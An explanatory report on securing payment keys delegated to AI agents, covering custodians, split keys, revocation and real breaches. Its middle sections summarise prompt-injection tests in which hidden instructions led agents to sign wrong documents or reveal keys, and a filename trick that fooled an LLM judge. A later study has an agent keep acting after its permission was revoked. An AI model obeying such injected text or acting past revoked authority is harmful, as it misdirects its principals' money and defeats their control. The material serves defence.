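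Nobody knows when the group stole the key. Microsoft's leading theory is that the group got it through an engineer's account that it had broken into between April and August 2021, but the Board found no evidence for this. If the theory is right, the key had probably already expired when the group took it.

The Board concludes that the key would have been invalid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, automated the process or set up alerts. This seems right, although an alert helps only if someone acts on it. A separate flaw made the damage much worse by letting a consumer key open business accounts.

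The stolen key belonged to the issuer, and a thief with an issuer's key can write any end date into forged tokens, so the lifetime of individual tokens gave no protection. The purchasing firm therefore needs an end date for the issuer's key as well as for the grants signed with it. The Board suggests replacing such keys automatically, for example every month, and Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* recommends every few weeks.

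The Board also describes a defence that doesn't depend on dates. When Google issues a token, it records it in a database, so it can refuse a forged token that has a valid signature but no entry. The purchasing firm's issuer could keep a similar list of grants for the bank to check, though payments would stop whenever the list was unavailable.

Removing a key from a list may not end its use immediately. Wiz warned that applications with a saved copy of Microsoft's list could go on trusting the stolen key until they fetched a new copy, which Microsoft advises doing at least once a day. If the bank also saves a copy of the firm's keys and refreshes it once a day, a stolen key may work for a day longer than the grant's term. Wiz also noted that the group could have used its access to create new access keys inside customers' applications, and those would keep working after the original key stopped.

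When the firm tests the grant's other limits, it should also test expiry by trying to send a $1 payment under an expired grant. It should repeat the test whenever either side changes its software.

### Signatures that never go stale

A signature can also remain valid after the occasion it was made for. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Salesloft's chat agent of the same name. According to The Hacker News (2026), the exchange confirmed that the attackers had used transactions signed in advance and said it had no evidence of compromised seed phrases (wallet recovery phrases).

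Drift runs on the Solana blockchain, where an ordinary signed transaction expires after roughly 90 seconds, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an account by the law firm Crowell & Moring. As an exception, Solana lets a signer use a durable nonce, which ties the transaction to a value stored on the blockchain and keeps the signature valid until someone changes that value. This is useful for people who sign on a device kept offline, but it also keeps a signature obtained by trickery valid.

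BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis based on public blockchain records, reconstructs the theft. Five people controlled the exchange's settings, and any two of them could approve a change, which took effect immediately. The attackers misled two of them into signing transactions that would hand over control. On 27 March the exchange changed the group's members, which made the signatures collected so far useless. By 30 March the attackers appeared to have enough new signatures. They submitted these two days later and emptied the exchange in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

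This was misuse in place, since the attackers never had the signers' keys. If the signatures had expired after 90 seconds, the attackers would have needed to trick both signers at almost the same moment and act immediately. An intruder in the purchasing agent could likewise stockpile signed payment instructions to submit later.

The grant's end date stops those instructions only if the bank checks that date when the payment arrives. If the bank relies on the date written in the instruction, a thief with an expired key can backdate an instruction and sign it. The bank should use its own clock and refuse any instruction more than a few minutes old. Each instruction should also name its grant, so that one signed under Monday's grant doesn't become valid again under Tuesday's. Replacing the key with every grant gives the same protection, much as the change of membership at Drift cancelled the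 first set of signatures.

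## Keeping the key with a custodian instead of the agent

Caps and end dates limit what a thief can do with a copied key. A firm can also make the key harder to copy by leaving it with a custodian, which is a device or another party that signs when the agent asks. The agent's own machine is a poor place for a key because the agent regularly reads text that strangers wrote. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) recount in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that OpenClaw, a widely used framework for running agents, lost private keys to a malicious email in under five minutes.

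### Four ways to hold a key

A vault is a server that stores secrets and releases them to programs that log in. When the purchasing agent has an invoice to pay, it logs in, receives its signing key, signs the payment in its own memory and then deletes the key. The agent keeps no key file on its disk, and the firm can replace the key in one place and see which programs fetched it. But the agent still holds the key while it signs, and Sambrook and Sovio point out that anyone who copies its memory at that moment can recover the key. An intruder may instead be able to copy the password or token the agent uses to log in to the vault, then fetch the key himself.

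A remote signer never releases the key. It may be a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for holding keys), a cloud provider's key service, or a secure enclave (a part of a processor whose memory the rest of the computer can't read). The agent sends the payment instruction and the name of the key to use. The signer checks that the request comes from the agent's login and fits its policy, then computes the signature internally and returns only the signature. With an enclave, the processor can also sign a statement containing a hash of the program inside. Before trusting the enclave with a key, the firm checks that this hash matches the hash of the program it has reviewed. A later version with a higher payment limit would have a different hash.

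A split key has no single holder. Several parties each keep a share and compute signatures together without ever assembling the key. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in Schnorr signatures, a common type. The signer picks a fresh random number k and computes

s = k + e × x

where x is the signing key and e is a number that depends on the message. Two parties can each do part of this sum. Suppose the key is 17, the agent's share is 12, the custodian's share is 5, and e is 3 for the payment in question. The agent picks 4 as its random number and the custodian picks 6.

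- The agent computes 4 + 3 × 12 = 40.
- The custodian computes 6 + 3 × 5 = 21.
- The two results add up to 61. A single signer with the key 17 and the random number 10 would have got the same answer, since 10 + 3 × 17 = 61.

Real shares have about 77 digits, the sums wrap around at a fixed limit, and the parties exchange extra messages so that neither can cheat by choosing its random number last. The bank checks the result against one public key and can't tell that two parties took part. Some schemes let any two of three parties sign, so the firm can lose one share and still sign. A multi-signature account has a similar purpose, but each party has a complete key and the verifier counts the signatures.

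Algithami presents split keys as a way to avoid depending on one key. Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO Audit Passed, $292M Left Anyway* describes how attackers took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a crypto-finance project that relied on a single signer to guard the money.

The fourth design requires the principal to approve each use. The custodian holds the key but signs a payment only after the manager has approved it on a separate device, such as a phone.

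| Design | Theft from the agent's machine | Misuse in place | Dishonest insider | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | The thief gets the key, from memory or with the agent's login | The agent signs anything, and only the bank's limits apply | A vault administrator can copy the key | The agent can't fetch the key |
| Remote signer | There is no key to copy, but a stolen login may still obtain signatures | The signer signs whatever its policy allows | An administrator can't copy the key out of good hardware, but may be able to give himself the use of it | Payments stop |
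| Split key | The thief gets one share and still needs the custodian's | The custodian adds its part to whatever its policy allows | One insider needs a second | If both shares are necessary, either party's failure stops payments |
| Approval of each use | The thief can only propose payments | The manager can refuse, if he looks closely | The manager can approve anything, and the custodian's staff may reach the key while it is in use | Payments wait for the custodian and for the manager |

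### What an intruder can still do

Suppose the purchasing agent's key is in a hardware security module, and a malicious add-on gives an intruder control of the agent's machine. The key isn't on that machine, but he can use the agent's login to send the module an instruction to pay $200 to an approved supplier who is working with him, and receive a valid signature. If the module signs everything that arrives through that login and the grant has no cumulative cap, he can empty the account as if he had copied the key. A cap in the agent's own program wouldn't stop him, just as it wouldn't stop someone with a copied key. If the module itself enforces a cumulative cap of $1,000, his sixth request fails, unless the agent's login can also change the module's settings, which would let him raise the cap and continue.

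Keeping the key with a custodian prevents an intruder in the agent from copying it, but the intruder can still ask for signatures. The custodian or the bank therefore has to check payments against the limits, and preferably both do. Only someone outside the agent should be able to lift those limits. The custodian can compare a payment with records the bank never sees, such as the firm's purchase orders. The bank's limits still apply if someone gets the key out of the custodian or finds another way to use it.

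When a custodian holds the key, an intruder using the agent's login can't get any more signatures once the custodian cancels that login. An intruder who has copied the key itself can use it from anywhere until the bank stops accepting it. Even with a custodian, signatures the intruder has already collected may still work, as they did at the Drift exchange.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a separate signer for agents that spend cryptocurrency. The signer and its spending rules run together in an isolated process, to which the agent can only send requests. For each request, the signer reads the recipient and amount from the payment itself and ignores the agent's description of it. It then runs eight checks, including a list of permitted addresses, a budget and a review of the first payment to any new recipient. A person decides on any payment that fails a check or that the signer can't read.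 The signer never signs a bare hash, because it can't tell from the hash what it would be approving. It accepts a higher limit only with a signature from the human owner's key.

Wang acknowledges that the guarantee no longer holds if the agent can reach the signing function by another route. The software exists, but its targets are hypotheses to be tested later. They include blocking at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or querying no more than 5% of legitimate ones.

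### Tests with the key in hardware

Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei measured what hardware alone achieves. They gave agents built on three language models access to a keystore that signs documents, then hid instructions in the text the agents read. Some instructions were to sign a different document, and others were to print the key.

| Attack | Without the authors' checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
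| Sign the wrong document (108 attempts) | 18 succeeded | 0 |
| Reveal the key (36 attempts) | 8 succeeded | 0 |
| All 144 attempts | 26 succeeded (18.1%) | 0 |

The key was in the keystore in all 108 attempts to get a wrong signature. One in six of these attempts still succeeded, because the keystore signed any request that came through a valid session. In the 36 attempts to reveal the key, the unprotected version kept it in an ordinary file, while the protected version had no file for the agent to read.

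A simple check prevented the wrong signatures. Before the agent reads anything, the operator stores a hash of the document to be signed. A program in front of the keystore then refuses to sign anything else, and the agent has no access to the command that stores the hash. The zero in the table therefore follows from the design, and the tests mainly confirm that the code works. The system completed all 20 legitimate tasks that the models attempted.

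This method requires knowing the right answer in advance. Sambrook and Sovio suggest fixing a payment's amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. The purchasing firm could do this whenever it has a purchase order, since it already knows the supplier and the price.

For cases where nobody can commit in advance, the system includes a second language model that judges whether a request fits the user's instructions. The judge sees the file's name but not its contents. The researchers tested it with the other checks off, using a tool whose description told the agent to sign the wrong file instead of contract.txt. When the wrong file was called appendix_b.txt, none of 60 attacks succeeded. When they renamed it contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the judge blocked nothing and 44 of 60 succeeded, compared with 45 of 60 without the judge. A fraudster who sends the purchasing agent a fake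 invoice will also choose a plausible name, so the firm should not rely on such a judge.

When the operator has stored no hash, the system's last safeguard is to ask a person for approval. This stopped every attack in that part of the tests, but nobody was answering the requests, and the system treated each timeout as a refusal. A real approver may say yes, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent usually did, even to a dangerous command.

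The rule-based checks and the signature took about 10 milliseconds with the simulated keystore used in most of the tests, and about 350 milliseconds with a real security chip. Adding the judge brought both times above a second. These delays don't matter for invoices, but the judge could handle fewer than one request a second, however many agents were waiting.

### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

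Yu and colleagues propose the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) for approving each operation. It has three roles. The requester is the agent, the authorizer is the principal or someone who decides for the principal, and the custodian keeps the secrets and uses them. The service that accepts the secret, here the bank, needs no changes.

During setup, the manager registers a passkey with the custodian. A passkey is a login key that stays inside a phone or security device. The custodian encrypts its store of secrets in such a way that opening it requires an unlocking key, which the manager's device recomputes each time. The custodian keeps no copy of the unlocking key, so it can't open its own store without the manager. A payment then takes six steps:

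1. The agent proposes an operation. The proposal names the secret and the exact action, who may carry it out, when the permission ends and how many times it may be used.
2. The custodian generates a random number that works only once and lapses within minutes. It sends this to the manager's device together with the proposal.
3. The device displays the operation. If the manager approves, the passkey signs a hash that covers both the operation and the random number. The same touch produces the unlocking key.
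4. The device sends the custodian a grant through an encrypted channel. The grant contains the operation, the signature and the unlocking key.
5. The custodian crosses off the random number and checks the end time. It then recomputes the hash from the operation it received and verifies the signature.
6. The custodian opens the store, uses the secret to carry out the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

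If an intruder changes the payee before the manager approves, the wrong payee appears on the manager's screen. If the intruder changes it after approval, the hash in step 5 no longer matches and the signature fails. The manager can also approve a list of operations with a single signature.

Yu and colleagues define seven properties that a system should have if it keeps an agent's key with a custodian. They consider the basic problem, in which an attacker controls the agent and the network, solved if a protocol has the first four. The other three cover break-ins at the custodian.

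| Property | What it requires | Does SUDP meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to an approval by the authorizer | Yes |
| Operation binding | Nobody can use an approval for a different operation | Yes |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can exceed the approved number of uses or end time | Yes |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An intruder in the agent learns no secret | Yes |
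| Confidentiality under storage breach | A copy of the custodian's stored data reveals no secret | Yes |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | An intruder who reads the custodian's memory during an operation learns no secret | Not by itself |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is useless in another | Yes, if the service cancels old secrets |

SUDP does not achieve the memory property because the custodian has to decrypt its whole store of secrets in step 6 to use one. Malicious code inside the custodian could therefore read every secret there while the agent pays a single invoice. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian in a secure enclave to prevent this. Their proofs for the other properties rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the device displaying the operation accurately. They have not yet checked the proofs with automated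 tools.

The protocol adds little delay. In 100 runs on one machine, a complete call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with the secret. But software stood in for the passkey, so nobody had to pick up a phone and read the screen. That human step will take thousands of times longer, and Yu and colleagues leave open how it would affect realistic work.

Requiring a separate approval for every operation brings back the conflict with standing authority, since a manager would have to be on call at 9 p.m. The protocol also lets the authorizer sign a grant for several uses, or for unlimited uses until an end date. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk, repeated tasks such as reading an inbox. An intruder who controls the agent can then trigger the operation as often as the grant permits. The intruder never sees the secret, but has the same power over the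 account as the agent while the grant lasts.

A loose grant also fits payments badly because the proofs assume that, once the authorizer has approved, the agent can't supply any detail that affects what the operation does. A grant to "pay any approved supplier up to $200" lets the agent choose the payee and amount, so it seems to fall outside that assumption. A loose grant also appears to weaken the protection of the store, because the custodian needs the unlocking key for every later use and has to keep it in memory until the grant ends instead of for a few milliseconds.

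Approving a list suits the purchasing agent better. At 5 p.m. the manager could sign one list of the evening's 20 invoices, with the exact payee and amount of each, and the agent could pay them at 9 p.m. The custodian would have to hold the unlocking key for those four hours, and an invoice that arrived at 6 p.m. would wait until the next day.

### One break, many customers

A custodian that serves many firms is a more attractive target than any one of them. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attack through Qubole, a data-processing service. Qubole's customers had configured their Amazon cloud accounts to trust its account, so an attacker with credentials from Qubole's account needed nothing from the customers themselves to enter theirs. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker entered several customers' accounts this way, collected data and secrets, and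 tested the further credentials he found.

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, count at least nine platforms hosting AI software that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and their updates add three more by 3 November. They link the attacks to large-scale theft of access to AI models. A firm that runs its agent on such a platform often stores the agent's credentials there as well, though a disclosure doesn't mean that attackers reached customers' signing keys.

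If one custodian holds the keys of the firm's 40 agents, the combined $40,000 is at risk, regardless of the custodian's liability under the contract. The loss stays within that figure even if the custodian fails completely, as long as the bank enforces the limits. If only the custodian enforces them, they fail when it does, and the loss could be larger.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents in which a separate signer holds every key and records what each agent does. A compromised agent can still ask for anything its grants allow. Ghosh states that the protocol does not protect against a compromised signer, and suggests running the signer separately from the agents, under a different user account, on a different machine or in a separately controlled environment.

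### Approving what nobody can read

The crypto exchange Bybit lost $1.46 billion on 21 February 2025, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, although nobody had stolen its signers' keys. The money was in a multi-signature account from Safe, and NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* reports that at least three people had to approve each transaction.

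BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) recounts how the attackers tricked a Safe developer, took over that person's machine and planted malicious code in Safe's website, where the signers prepared and reviewed transactions. The code acted only on Bybit's wallets, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, so Safe's other customers saw nothing odd. When Bybit's staff came to approve a routine transfer, the website showed the transfer they expected. But their hardware signing devices received a different transaction, which replaced the program that ran the account with one the attackers controlled.

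The signing devices could have exposed the fraud if they had displayed the transaction in readable form. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the failure partly to blind signing, which means approving data that the device can't show in plain terms. Requiring three approvals gave little extra protection because all three people relied on the same website to see what they were signing.

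An automatic custodian can make the same mistake. If the purchasing agent sends its signer a hash with the note "invoice 4471, $180", the signer can check the note but not the payment. Wang's rule that the signer must read the payment itself addresses this. A signer that allowed only ordinary transfers to known addresses would probably have refused Bybit's transaction, because it wasn't a transfer.

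The custodian and the bank must also interpret each instruction the same way. Ghosh found that some programs read the internet address 0127.0.0.1 as 127.0.0.1 and others as 87.0.0.1, so a checker can approve a message for one address and the program that acts on its decision can send it to another. Programs could also confuse cents with dollars, so the firm should repeat its test of a payment just over the limit in every format the bank accepts.

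### Raising the limits from inside

Resolv issues USR, a crypto token meant to be worth one dollar. According to an analysis by the blockchain company Chainalysis, described in CryptoPotato's *How the $25M Resolv USR Minting Heist Happened*, a single key that Resolv kept in Amazon's key service could approve the creation of new tokens. On 22 March 2026 attackers used the key to create 80 million USR and exchanged what they could for ether. Resolv's first statement, quoted in The Record's *Hacker walks away with $24.5 million after breaching Resolv DeFi platform*, blamed "a compromised private key".

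Resolv's later report describes something closer to misuse of the key service. Two accounts of that report, Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* and Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, agree on the main steps:

1. The attackers broke into another project, where one of Resolv's contractors had worked, and obtained a login to Resolv's code repositories.
2. They added an automated task there that stole credentials for Resolv's cloud systems.
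3. They tried to gain the use of the signing key, and the access rules refused them several times.
4. They found a more powerful role in the cloud system that could edit the key's access rules, and used it to give themselves permission to sign.

According to this account, the attackers did not need to copy the key. The key service enforced its rules until someone with permission to change those rules changed them.

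The smart contract didn't stop the attackers either, because it checked the signature but set no maximum on the amount of USR created. According to Rekt, they deposited $100,000 and used the key to approve 50 million USR in return. About 80 minutes later, they created another 30 million. A limit in the contract would have applied no matter how the attackers got their signatures, and Resolv now plans to add one.

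### A test of separation

A firm can check its own setup for this weakness by looking for any single person, machine or login that could both use the key and raise its limits, as Resolv's powerful role could. Using the key includes getting someone else to sign with it. Raising the limits includes editing the supplier list, issuing a new grant, or giving oneself permission to do either.

The test for the purchasing agent might look like this:

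| Person, machine or login | How it could use the key | How it could raise the limits | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's login | Ask the custodian for a signature | Edit the custodian's settings, if the login has that right | Let the login request signatures and nothing else |
| The cloud administrator | Give himself access to the key | Edit the key's access rules | Require a second person for any change to those rules |
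| The developer | Release a version of the agent that requests fraudulent payments | Release a version of the custodian's program with higher limits | Have someone else release the custodian's updates |
| The finance manager | Log in to the agent's machine | Sign a new grant with the owner key | Remove the manager's access to the agent's machine |
| The custodian's staff | Run the signing system directly | Change the custodian's limits | Set the cumulative cap at the bank, where the custodian can't change it |

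Some overlaps are less obvious. If password resets for the agent's login and for the bank's administration page go to one mailbox, whoever reads that mailbox can get into both. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, the programmers' ordinary tools could reach the hardware directly, bypassing the checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore advise giving the agent a different key from the one people use, and keeping the direct route off any machine where the agent can run commands. An enclave can keep insiders out of the signing by holding a key that no person can reach, but anyone who can replace the enclave's program still belongs in the table.

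A firm with one employee can divide these powers between machines instead of people. The agent can run on a server, with the owner key on a phone that has no login to that server. The bank can add protection by waiting a day before applying any increase in the limit and sending notice of it to a second address. Then even someone who had taken both the server and the phone could spend only the old limit on the first day.

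## Noticing a theft and cutting off the key

Caps, end dates and custodians limit the damage from a theft even if nobody has noticed it. Once somebody notices, the firm can stop the thief before those limits do. But copying a key leaves no trace on its own, so the first sign of a theft usually appears when the thief uses the key.

### Signs that somebody else has the key

The clearest sign of a stolen key is a payment that the agent has no record of making. The firm can look for one by comparing the bank's list of payments with the agent's log every day, or every few minutes if the bank supplies its list automatically. However, an intruder on the agent's machine may be able to add log entries that match the fraudulent payments.

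Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving a request should keep the record, rather than the agent. The service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that allows additions but no changes. The owner finds the receipts by searching for a hash of the token that the agent presents to services. A thief who presents the same token leaves receipts under the same hash, so the owner can see requests that the agent never logged. Each receipt takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing, but Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue them. For payments, the owner can use the bank statement in much the same way.

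Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, includes a check for copied keys. A program separate from the agent keeps its keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. Each signature covers the service's address, a random number the service has just chosen, the requested action, a hash of the grant and a counter. The counter goes up with every signature, and the service refuses any signature whose counter is not higher than the last it accepted.

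Suppose a thief copies the key when the counter stands at 100, and the agent then signs numbers 101 to 103. If the thief signs with 101, the bank refuses and knows that something is wrong. If the thief instead signs with a much higher number, such as 500, the bank pays. But the agent's next signature has the number 104, so the bank learns that two parties are using the same key. It can't tell which is the thief, so under Ganesan's rule it revokes the key.

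The alarm may come late because it needs another signature from the agent. If the agent pays invoices daily at 9 p.m. and the thief starts at 10 p.m., the bank notices 23 hours later. The firm could shorten this delay by having the agent sign a harmless status message to the bank every five minutes. Honest use can also set off the alarm if several copies of an agent share one key, and *AI Identity* points out that one agent identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous copies. Each copy would need its own key. Ganesan has not built the system, so nobody has measured how often it would raise false alarms.

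Use of the key from a new internet address is a weaker sign of theft. If the purchasing agent always runs on one server, the bank can flag or refuse instructions from any other address. This works poorly if the agent's cloud provider keeps moving it to new addresses, and it doesn't work against an intruder who sends payments through the agent's own machine.

The firm can also plant a decoy credential, a fake key that no legitimate program has reason to use. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys by having AI agents try to steal records from a mock service. In the first test, a debugging page leaked the real key and the decoys were elsewhere. The agent ignored the decoys, read the real key and exported the records in six requests.

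Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model, changing what the debugging page contained:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Contained a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from removing the real key. The decoy identified the attacker so that the service could block it. In a separate test with a decoy login, the service refused the attacker's still-valid token within 303 milliseconds, while an honest client completed all 100 of its requests. In another test, however, an honest agent used the decoy instead of the correct key in its instructions, and the service cut it off. Ghifiardi therefore recommends blocks that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute ones in these tests. The tests used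 small models and only one mock service, so stronger attackers may behave differently.

The purchasing firm could keep the real key with a custodian and put a decoy on the agent's machine, where a thief would expect to find a key. The bank would reject any payment signed with the decoy and alert the manager to the attempt. The decoy has to be somewhere the agent never reads.

A thief who stays within the limits may leave none of these signs. Suppose an intruder sends the agent false $180 invoices from an approved supplier who is part of the fraud. The agent pays them from its usual address, its counter rises as usual, its log matches the bank statement, and nobody touches the decoy. The firm may find out only when somebody asks where the goods are. A thief can also copy the key and leave it unused for months, and checks on the key's use can't detect the theft during that time.

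A prompt alarm limits the damage only if someone acts on it. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), someone used a stolen publishing token on 17 February 2026 to release an altered version of Cline, an AI coding agent. The AI Incident Database reproduces a security company's report that its monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline's developers had revoked the token within about eight hours of the release. The firm should decide in advance who receives an alarm at 3 a.m. and make sure that person can revoke the key without asking anyone.

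### The order of the response

The manager should take these steps as quickly as possible, without waiting to learn how the thief got the key:

1. **Stop signing at the custodian.** This takes one setting and shuts out an intruder who is using the agent's login. Any new signature after that must come from a copied key, which helps in sorting out the payments later.
2. **Revoke the grant at every verifier, using the owner key.** The thief can sign anything the agent can, so a verifier must not let the agent's key reverse a revocation. The firm needs a list of every bank, shop and service that accepts the grant, and should write it before a theft. If it has lost the owner key too, it needs another way to prove its identity to the bank.
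3. **Destroy the renewal credentials.** Otherwise the thief can get a new grant, as the Drift attacker could have done with refresh tokens. The manager should also check whether the issuer has signed any grants since the suspected theft, and revoke those.
4. **Move what the key can still reach.** Some verifiers may receive the revocation late or not at all. The money should go to an account over which neither the key nor the agent's machine has any power. In a simple crypto wallet, no grant exists to revoke, so this step comes first.
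5. **Revoke the sub-agents.** Some of them may be the thief's own, and they can outlast the stolen key.
6. **Issue a new key only once the way in is closed.** Until then, the thief may be able to take the new key by the same route as the old one.

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes a custody scheme for accounts that need several approvals, in which each approver reveals a one-time secret when approving a payment. If the payment hasn't yet gone through, a thief with enough approvers' signing keys can reuse the revealed secrets to authorise a different payment. The paper therefore recommends immediately freezing every unfinished payment that already has an approval from a stolen key.

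The theft from Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, shows why the sixth step should wait. Attackers took a privileged token from its developers in late February 2026, and the developers replaced their credentials on 1 March. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, they did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The entry says the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets, but it doesn't establish that they did. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to code that stole credentials. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, confirms that the attackers had kept access through credentials that were still valid.

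### A theft minute by minute

In this example, the purchasing agent fetches its key from a vault whenever it signs. The grant caps each payment at $200 but doesn't limit the total, and the account holds $50,000. An intruder on the agent's machine copies the key and the agent's vault login, then pays a dishonest supplier once a minute. The bank's servers save the status of each grant for up to five minutes before checking it again.

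| Minute | What happens | Lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The intruder copies the key and the vault login | $0 |
| 1 | The first fraudulent payment goes through | $200 |
| 10 | The agent signs a payment with a counter that is too low, and the bank alerts the manager | $2,000 |
| 14 | The manager blocks the vault login, but the thief's copy of the key still works | $2,800 |
| 16 | The manager revokes the grant with the owner key, but one bank server still relies on its saved copy | $3,200 |
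| 17 | The manager cancels the renewal credential and finds no new grants | $3,400 |
| 19 | The manager moves the remaining $46,200 to another account | $3,800 |
| 21 | The bank's last saved copy lapses | $3,800 |
| 25 | The manager revokes the sub-agents' grants | $3,800 |
| Next day | The firm rebuilds the agent on a clean machine and issues a new key | $3,800 |

Moving the money two minutes before the saved copy expired prevented two more payments. If the bank had refreshed its copies only once a day, moving the money would have protected almost everything left in the account. Under Ganesan's rule, the bank itself would have revoked the key at minute 10, limiting the loss to about $2,000.

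Now suppose the manager issues a new key first, at minute 14, because suppliers are waiting. The intruder still has the vault login and fetches the new key within seconds. The manager revokes the old grant at minute 16, believes the theft is over and leaves the money in the account. If the agent has no more invoices to pay that day, no counter alarm follows. The intruder empties the account at minute 250, so replacing the key too early costs the firm an extra $46,200.

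A $1,000 cumulative cap would have limited the loss to $1,000 in both versions, provided the new grant drew on the same budget as the old one.

### Why revocation takes time

Verifiers save approvals because checking every request with a central server would be slow, and a saved approval remains usable until the verifier checks again. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured this delay in a program that checks agents' requests to cloud systems. The program checked for revocations every five seconds and kept each answer for up to five seconds. The longest delay before it refused all requests was 5.2 seconds, and the average was 2.6. If it lost contact with the revocation service, it refused everything once its saved answers ran out, which is safe but stops honest agents too. Other designs allow much longer delays. Figuera's lets owners rely on a saved list of valid keys for 24 hours. Parakhin's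 comparison of revocation methods found that the same delay does more harm when the agent, or the thief, works faster.

Some verifiers never check whether a key has been revoked. C2PA, a standard for signing photos and videos to show where they came from, makes checking for revoked certificates optional for privacy reasons. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) found that many programs following the standard fail to check revocation properly. In one example, one program still reported a signature as valid more than six months later, while another rejected it. A shop that checks grants offline could likewise keep accepting a stolen key until the grant expires.

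On a blockchain, a revocation is a transaction and has no effect until the network includes it in a block. This takes about ten minutes on average on Bitcoin and seconds on many other networks. A thief who sees the pending revocation may offer a higher fee to get a withdrawal in first.

### When a revocation arrives but nothing changes

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied what happens between sending a revocation and enforcing it. Their system had gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools and decide which requests to allow. They divide a revocation into six stages:

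- The issuer records the revocation.
- The issuer's system queues a message about it.
- The receiving system acknowledges the message.
- The receiving system stores it.
- Every gateway starts refusing requests and confirms this.
- No forbidden action gets through during a stated period afterwards.

Liu, Yu and Zhang built this system on 16 cloud machines, with eight gateways divided between two receiving systems. In each of 30 rounds, they revoked an agent's permission and then tried the same 225 actions, such as creating a file or adding a database entry. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225. They then cut the connection between one receiving system and its four gateways. That receiving system still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 actions assigned to them. Once the connection was restored, the gateways again refused every action. A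 second set of 16 machines gave the same results.

The failure rate of 112 in 225, or about 50%, reflects only how the researchers divided the work, not how often real revocations fail. The experiment does show that the receiving system can return a successful reply even when half of the gateways ignore the revocation.

The researchers repeated the test with a working agent that chose its own next steps, using GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, on ten tasks. They revoked its permission after its first action. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation message stopped at the receiving system, the agent made 344 more calls, all of which went through, and 145 changed files or databases. The agent made more calls in the second case partly because an agent whose calls keep succeeding has more reason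 to continue.

A "revocation received" message doesn't mean the bank's servers have applied the revocation, so the manager should wait for the bank to confirm that they have. The manager can then sign a $1 payment with the old key and check that the bank refuses it. The test should cover every route to the account, such as the payment interface and the mobile app, because each may have its own gateway. The bank's confirmation is still necessary because one refusal doesn't show that every server behind that route has applied the revocation.

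### Proving that the old authority has ended

Even if a gateway rejects every request signed with a revoked key, work that it accepted earlier can still go ahead. If the purchasing agent schedules a payment on Monday for Friday, and the firm revokes the agent's key on Wednesday, the bank may still pay on Friday.

Zhu and Wang (2026), who earlier devised the scheme that counts unconfirmed payments as spent, address this problem in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. An agent can leave behind queued messages, timers, reservations and credentials for other agents, any of which may still cause actions after the agent has stopped. In their example, the controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit. But a message is still waiting in another company's queue, and a worker there later turns a reservation into a real transaction.

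Their protocol produces a certificate that the old authority can no longer cause anything new. It works in five steps:

1. The firm permanently records that the old authority has ended, and issues nothing more under it.
2. Every service involved installs a fence, a rule at the point of no return that refuses any action relying on the old authority.
3. Each service lists the actions it accepted before its fence went up and signs a receipt for each.
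4. Services account for every message that passed between them under the old authority. Two services could otherwise both report that they had no work left while a message was travelling from one to the other.
5. A checker combines the reports and gives one of three answers.

The checker returns "quiescent" if everything is accounted for and "not quiescent" if it has evidence that anything is still active. Otherwise it must return "indeterminate", such as when a service hasn't confirmed its fence, reports conflict, or a service can't list its pending work. The checker can't change this to "quiescent" just because time has passed, since a silent service may still act. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers neither a full list of pending work nor a reliable fence, no method can always give the right yes-or-no answer from the remaining evidence.

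They tested the protocol with 17 cases in a simulated system. In the main comparison, a separate program scheduled an action under the old authority before anybody tried to stop it:

| Measure taken | Cases | Was the late action accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Request cancellation | 2 | Yes |
| End the old authority, without a fence | 1 | Yes |
| End the old authority and install a fence | 2 | No |

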